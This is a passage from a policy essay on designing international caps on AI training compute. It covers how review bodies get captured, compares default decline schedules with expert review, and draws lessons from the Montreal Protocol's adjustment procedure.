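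In January 2025 the Trump administration removed every member again, according to The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*. Reilly (2025), in *‘Do what y’all need to do’*, reports that internal emails contained virtually no explanation for the removals. The seats stayed empty for more than a year. The seven new members, named in the agency's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026), include two state regulators, an employee of a steelmaker and an employee of a company that makes carbon black, a soot-like industrial powder. The chair is the consultant who led the divided review in Trump's first term. None of the seven is an academic researcher, although academics usually hold most of the seats, as Reilly and Guillén (2026) note in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*.

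The soot limit nevertheless remained at 9 micrograms per cubic meter. In November 2025 the EPA asked the court to cancel the rule that set this limit, which would have spared the agency a new rulemaking with public comment, according to Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. The judges refused in June 2026. Control of the committee was not enough to change the limit quickly, because the existing limit stayed in force until the agency completed a lawful procedure. The same protection would work for a compute cap only if the cap kept falling by default.

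The episode also suggests that giving experts more power can politicize their selection. The lawyer's commentary *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC* (Mondaq) suggests that membership became politically contested because courts give the committee's advice so much weight. Political actors would have even more reason to seek control of a compute review body whose proposals took effect automatically.

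### How well the safeguards work

Medicine provides good evidence for compelled disclosure. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. In the journals, 94 per cent of the trials looked successful, but the agency judged that only 51 per cent were. The agency knew this because companies had to register their trials and submit the results. A cap treaty could likewise require developers to register large experiments before they knew the outcome, so that reviewers could ask about any that went unreported. The requirement would have to cover experiments below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, because most new methods begin there.

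Independent experiments catch false results that checking paperwork misses. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. The company admitted the next year that its software detected the tests and reduced emissions only during them. Reviewers of AI systems could similarly run tests that resemble ordinary use, with questions and dates the developer does not know. Repeating a random sample of submitted results would also deter widespread fraud. If reviewers repeated one in ten, they would have an 88 per cent chance of checking at least one of twenty falsified results, but only a 10 per cent chance of checking the false result if a company falsified a single important one. Reviewers should therefore always repeat the results that determine the cap.

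Neither measure reveals a method that a company never submits, so reviewers also need informants. Alexander Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where they could claim a share of the money the government recovered, but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Protecting informants from dismissal may therefore achieve less than both protecting and rewarding them. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends protected reporting channels, and the treaty would also have to override secrecy agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away their shares if they refused. A claim about a training method is easier to check than most allegations, because reviewers can run the method.

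Published reasons and dissents make capture easier to see, but they do not prevent it. The divided soot committee published both sides' arguments, and the Trump administration's 2017 rule failed in court because the agency had not justified it. Yet the United States raised its export limits even though its reasons were weak. A treaty should also require reasons for dismissing a reviewer, because the EPA was able to dismiss its whole committee in 2025 without giving any.

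Staggered terms limit how much of a panel one government can replace. If a nine-member panel had nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, a government in office for four years could appoint at most four members. But this works only if nobody can dismiss members at will, and the clean-air advisers had no protection against that.

The evidence for cooling-off periods, which bar former staff from joining a company they reviewed, comes mainly from studies like the one of patent examiners. These studies show that the prospect of a future job can influence decisions, but they don't test a ban. A two-year ban would at least make the secrets staff had learned less valuable. If efficiency tripled each year, the best methods would be about nine times more efficient by the time the ban ended. The body would probably have to pay people during the ban, or it would struggle to recruit from the industry.

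Rival expert teams make it harder to decide a review's outcome by choosing who sits on one panel. *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026) reports that former clean-air advisers regrouped again in July 2026 to do the official committee's work in parallel. Those advisers can read most of the evidence in scientific journals, but an outside team reviewing a compute cap could not study secret training methods. Scher and colleagues partly solve this by having the United States and China verify compliance separately with the same information. Each team would have a strong reason to expose a false report from the other country. But if both governments wanted larger training runs, neither team would have much reason to challenge an efficiency estimate that was too low.

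## Combining a default decline with expert review

A treaty can combine a fixed decline schedule with expert review. In the simplest form of one-way review, the cap falls on dates set in the treaty, and a review body may set a lower cap but not a higher one. If governments block the body's proposals, the cap still falls on schedule.

### Two kinds of hybrid

In the basic hybrid, the cap in force is the smaller of the scheduled cap and the latest cap from the review body:

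Cap in force = min(C0 / s^t, latest reviewed cap)

In the running example, the schedule gives a cap of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. If the review body had set a cap of 5 × 10^22 FLOP by then, that cap would apply because it is lower. If it had set 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the schedule's cap would apply.

The printed schedule takes no account of what the reviewers find. Once they have set a cap well below it, the cap stays constant until the schedule catches up. A second version avoids this by restarting the decline from each revised cap. If the body measures an efficiency gain of G and u years have passed since its data date:

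Cap in force = C0 / (G × s^u)

Suppose the body finds a twentyfold gain after two years. When its decision takes effect six months later, the cap is 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP. A year later, the cap is 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, even if governments have blocked the next review.

The table compares these designs with a schedule alone and review alone. It assumes that the cap starts at the right level and that the schedule lowers it smoothly by a factor of three each year. Reviews take effect on each anniversary, using accurate measurements that are six months old and adding no safety margin. The figures show drift at the end of the third and sixth years, just before the reset. A figure below 1 means the cap is stricter than its drafters intended.

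| Design | 1.5-fold growth, year 3 | 1.5-fold growth, year 6 | Threefold growth, both years | Sixfold growth, year 3 | Sixfold growth, year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule alone | 0.13 | 0.016 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Review alone | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Basic hybrid | 0.13 | 0.016 | 1 | 8 | 14.7 |
| Restarted decline, tightening only | 0.13 | 0.016 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Restarted decline, either direction | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

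If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the basic hybrid eventually does no better than review alone. From the fourth year, every reviewed cap is so far below the printed schedule that the schedule has no effect before the next reset. Restarting the decline at each reset keeps drift below about 2.8, because the cap keeps falling between resets and only the unexpected half of the growth accumulates.

The peak of 2.8 depends on two drafting details. If the cap fell in quarterly steps, the peak would be about 3.7. If the decline restarted on the day the new cap took effect, instead of on the data date, the peak would be 4.9. The treaty text therefore has to name the date from which the decline runs.

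Restarting the decline also limits the damage from deadlock. If efficiency grew sixfold a year and governments blocked the reset due after six years, drift a year later would be 88 under either review alone or the basic hybrid, but 5.7 with a restarted decline. With a restarted decline, a tenfold jump in efficiency on top of threefold growth would raise drift to 10 until the corrected cap took effect, compared with a peak of 52 in the earlier example of review alone.

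The ban on loosening does harm if efficiency grows more slowly than the schedule assumes, because reviewers can see that the cap is too strict but are not allowed to raise it. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the cap is eight times too strict after three years and sixty-four times too strict after six.

A mistaken estimate also affects the cap for longer when the decline restarts. Suppose the true gain after two years is ninefold but the reviewers report twentyfold. Under the basic hybrid, the printed schedule would fall below their mistaken cap less than three months after that cap took effect. If the decline restarted from the mistaken cap and nobody could raise it, the cap would stay at 45 per cent of the correct level for as long as efficiency tripled each year.

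Such mistakes would be common. If each yearly estimate were equally likely to be double or half the true gain, the chance of at least one doubled estimate in five reviews would be 97 per cent. The body could not use a later, lower estimate to undo the resulting cut, so the strictest estimate would determine the cap.

### The case for tightening only

Scher and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because setting one too high could be disastrous. Setting one too low does less lasting harm because governments can raise it later.

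This difference in harm justifies a cautious estimate, but it does not by itself justify a ban on loosening. Suppose that a cap too loose by some factor does k times as much harm as one too strict by the same factor, and that harm rises with the logarithm of the error. The best cap then satisfies:

Probability that the cap is too loose = 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 9, governments should accept a 10 per cent chance that the cap is too loose. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for yearly efficiency growth runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, the cap after one year should be 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If later evidence showed that growth of more than 20-fold was very unlikely, the same rule would give a higher cap.

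The stronger argument for one-way review is political. Reviewers who can raise the cap will face the pressures from developers and governments described earlier. If they cannot raise it, a company gains less from pressuring them, though it can still try to prevent a cut. A falling default also means that deadlock favours the government that wants a stricter cap, as in the earlier two-country example.

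### What could go wrong

An overly strict cap does harm. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their plan would limit the loss by keeping existing models available, but a falling cap would gradually stop developers from training even specialised replacements.

Governments may also leave the treaty. A state that considers the cap eight times too strict, and sees no lawful way to raise it, gains little by staying. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in similar circumstances. If a country with many AI chips left, its developers would face no cap, which could be far more dangerous than moderately raising the cap for everyone.

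Negotiators who foresee this may write a weak schedule at the start. If they chose a yearly divisor of 1.5 and efficiency tripled each year, a restarted decline with working reviews would still keep drift below 2.8. But if governments blocked every review, drift would double each year. A weak schedule is therefore a tolerable first offer to reluctant states only if the reviewers can tighten it without a long political fight.

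### Letting the cap rise again

The treaty could allow a supermajority to loosen the cap. Suppose a council of fifteen could raise it only with at least ten votes, including those of the United States and China. If each member independently had an even chance of supporting an increase, it would pass about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under a simple majority. As a further safeguard, the treaty could limit any increase to the amount needed to restore the intended effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency had grown 1.5-fold a year for three years, for example, the council could raise the cap from 3.7 × 10^22 to at most 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

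With restarted declines and sixfold growth, the cap would fall below 10^22 FLOP at the third anniversary. Drafters could set a floor of 10^22 FLOP for the default decline but allow the review body to lower the cap further once inspectors could monitor smaller clusters. Once the cap reached the floor, deadlock in the review body would again loosen the limit.

An exemption could let one project, such as a hospital consortium's medical model, exceed the cap without raising it for everyone. To limit the abuse described earlier, the technical body could set a compute limit for the project's training run, inspect the training data and restrict access to the finished model.

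Expiry dates could correct mistaken cuts. A cut below the printed schedule might expire after two years, returning the cap to the schedule, unless the technical body renewed it. This helps when the reviewers have overestimated efficiency, but if efficiency did grow sixfold a year, a lapse after four years would raise drift to 16. The technical body should therefore be able to renew a cut without the council's approval.

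Governments could also keep the power to override the cap, provided they publicly justified using it, as with the escape clauses discussed under monetary policy. A supermajority requirement is better protection where voters pay little attention, because it does not depend on their disapproval.

### The Montreal Protocol's schedule and its revisions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The Protocol is the best precedent for combining a default decline with expert review because its cuts take effect on dates set in the treaty, and its parties can change the cuts on expert advice.

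The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), first froze each country's CFC consumption at its 1986 level. Consumption then had to fall to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The last cut would take effect by default unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

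The Protocol counts chemicals in a way that resembles effective compute. It multiplies the quantity of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage a given amount does, and adds up the results for each group. The parties can revise these potentials when the science changes.

Since 1990, the parties have had to assess the controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. The panels report their conclusions, and the parties decide how to respond.

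To change the schedule for a chemical already on the list, the parties use a procedure called adjustment. Article 2(9) of the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out these steps:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Assessment | The parties rely on the expert assessments |
| Notice | The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting |
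| First attempt | The parties make every effort to reach consensus |
| Last resort | Two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developing and developed countries |
| Entry into force | Six months after formal notification, unless the decision gives another date |
| Effect | Binding on every party, without new ratification |

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, emphasises that this is unusual. An adjustment binds even governments that voted against it, whereas many treaties let a dissenting state opt out of a new rule or require every state to ratify it. The double majority dates from 1990. Before that, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption, which gave more weight to the biggest users. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the Protocol provides little evidence of whether an outvoted major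 power would comply.

The procedure saved considerable time. The adjustments from the London meeting of June 1990 entered into force on 7 March 1991 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1991). An amendment from the same meeting, which added new chemicals and needed ratification, entered into force seventeen months later, on 10 August 1992 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993).

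### Successive accelerations

*Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (UN Environment Programme [UNEP], 1990) replaced the halving of CFC consumption with a complete phase-out by 2000. *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (UNEP, 1992) moved the deadline up to 1996. The table shows the share of its 1986 CFC consumption that each schedule allowed a developed country, before exemptions.

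| Year beginning in January | 1987 text | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

From 1994 to 1999, the original schedule would have allowed each developed country a total of 4.35 times its 1986 consumption. The London schedule lowered this to 2.45 times, and the Copenhagen schedule to 0.5 times. Together, the two revisions cut the total allowed over those six years by almost 90%.

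The London revision dropped the 1993 cut to 80 per cent and kept consumption frozen until 1995, in return for much deeper cuts afterwards. It also committed the parties to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, so they had in effect chosen the review's direction before seeing its evidence.

They also acted on alarming measurements. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reports that ozone levels over northern Europe were 20 per cent below normal in January 1992, and that such findings spurred the Copenhagen decision. In Copenhagen they also brought the halon phase-out forward from 2000 to 1994.

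The parties then turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as less harmful substitutes for CFCs. In 1995 they lowered one component of the HCFC limit from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* reports that they agreed a much larger acceleration in 2007, after governments from developed and developing countries had submitted six proposals. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* sets out the new steps.

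| Country group | Main reductions from its baseline | End of ordinary consumption | Allowance for servicing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed | 75% by 2010, 90% by 2015 | 2020 | 0.5% until 2030 |
| Developing | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 | 2030 | Average of 2.5% until 2040 |

Developing countries also agreed to freeze consumption in 2013, three years earlier than planned, according to EFCTC, a European industry body. In return, the parties promised stable and sufficient funding. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' agreed additional costs of complying.

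UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The parties made none between 1999 and 2007, but the default schedule of cuts continued through those years without a new vote.

### Exemptions and loosening

The Protocol lets the parties permit limited production or consumption after a phase-out date for uses they agree are essential. In 1992 they set up a process to evaluate countries' applications, and DeSombre reports that they refused a number of them. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, has a similar exemption for critical uses. According to a UNEP meeting report, effective alternatives had replaced 99 per cent of its controlled uses by 2016, and only a few requests remained.

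The adjustment procedure can also loosen a schedule. UNEP's *Decision XXX/2*, from 2018, allowed developed countries to use small amounts of HCFCs beyond 2020 to service fire-protection equipment and for a few specialised purposes, including making rocket engines and treating burns. The parties adopted it after their technology panel reported a continuing need. The Montreal Protocol therefore combines a default schedule with review that can tighten or loosen it, although most adjustments have tightened it.

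Developing countries could also delay the original controls by ten years, and they may notify the secretariat if inadequate funding or technology transfer prevents them from complying. The Protocol then suspends its non-compliance procedure until the parties have considered the case, so a country can ask for help without leaving the agreement or openly breaking it.

### Why it worked, and what compute lacks

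DeSombre attributes much of the Protocol's success to industry. American companies expected strict domestic rules and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international regulation during the negotiations, and companies that developed substitutes could sell them in the markets the treaty created. As a result, the phase-out cost far less than many had predicted.

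Chemical companies could replace CFCs with products that did less damage to the ozone layer. The largest AI developers would have no comparable product under a compute cap. They could sell access to existing models, but the obvious substitute for more compute is a better algorithm, which lets a developer reach the capability the cap was meant to prevent and so makes the cap out of date.

Algorithmic efficiency also changes faster than a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is nearly constant even though scientists may revise their estimate of it. Efficiency may grow several-fold in a year. The London adjustments took at least fourteen months from proposal to entry into force, including six months' notice. In that time, threefold yearly growth in efficiency would have loosened an unchanged compute cap about 3.7-fold. Assessments every four years would also be much too slow.

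Reviewers of a compute cap would depend on AI laboratories for much of their evidence, whereas scientists could measure the ozone layer without permission from chemical companies. DeSombre also notes that the scientific uncertainty about ozone was easier to resolve than that in comparable environmental problems, and that the controlled chemicals had fairly limited uses.

A black market in CFCs grew during the 1990s, but DeSombre judged that it was probably not fatal to the Montreal Protocol. Each smuggled tonne added only a little to the damage, whereas one illegal training run could produce the model an AI treaty was meant to prevent. For the same reason, exemptions that were tolerable for asthma inhalers or fire extinguishers would be riskier for large models.

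The Protocol's ban on trade in controlled chemicals with non-members gave countries a reason to join. Access to advanced AI chips could be a similar incentive, since few companies can make them. But the United States and China have more influence over such a system than any CFC user had over the ozone treaty, and each could do more damage by leaving.

### No hybrid in the AI drafts

None of the AI proposals discussed so far combines a binding default decline with expert review. Other proposals may do so.

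*Training Compute Thresholds* comes closest to combining the two, with its published projections for a reporting threshold. These projections are not binding, so if a review is missed, the old threshold stays in force. A cap treaty could make them the default by stating that the lower end of each projected range takes effect on a set date unless the council votes otherwise.
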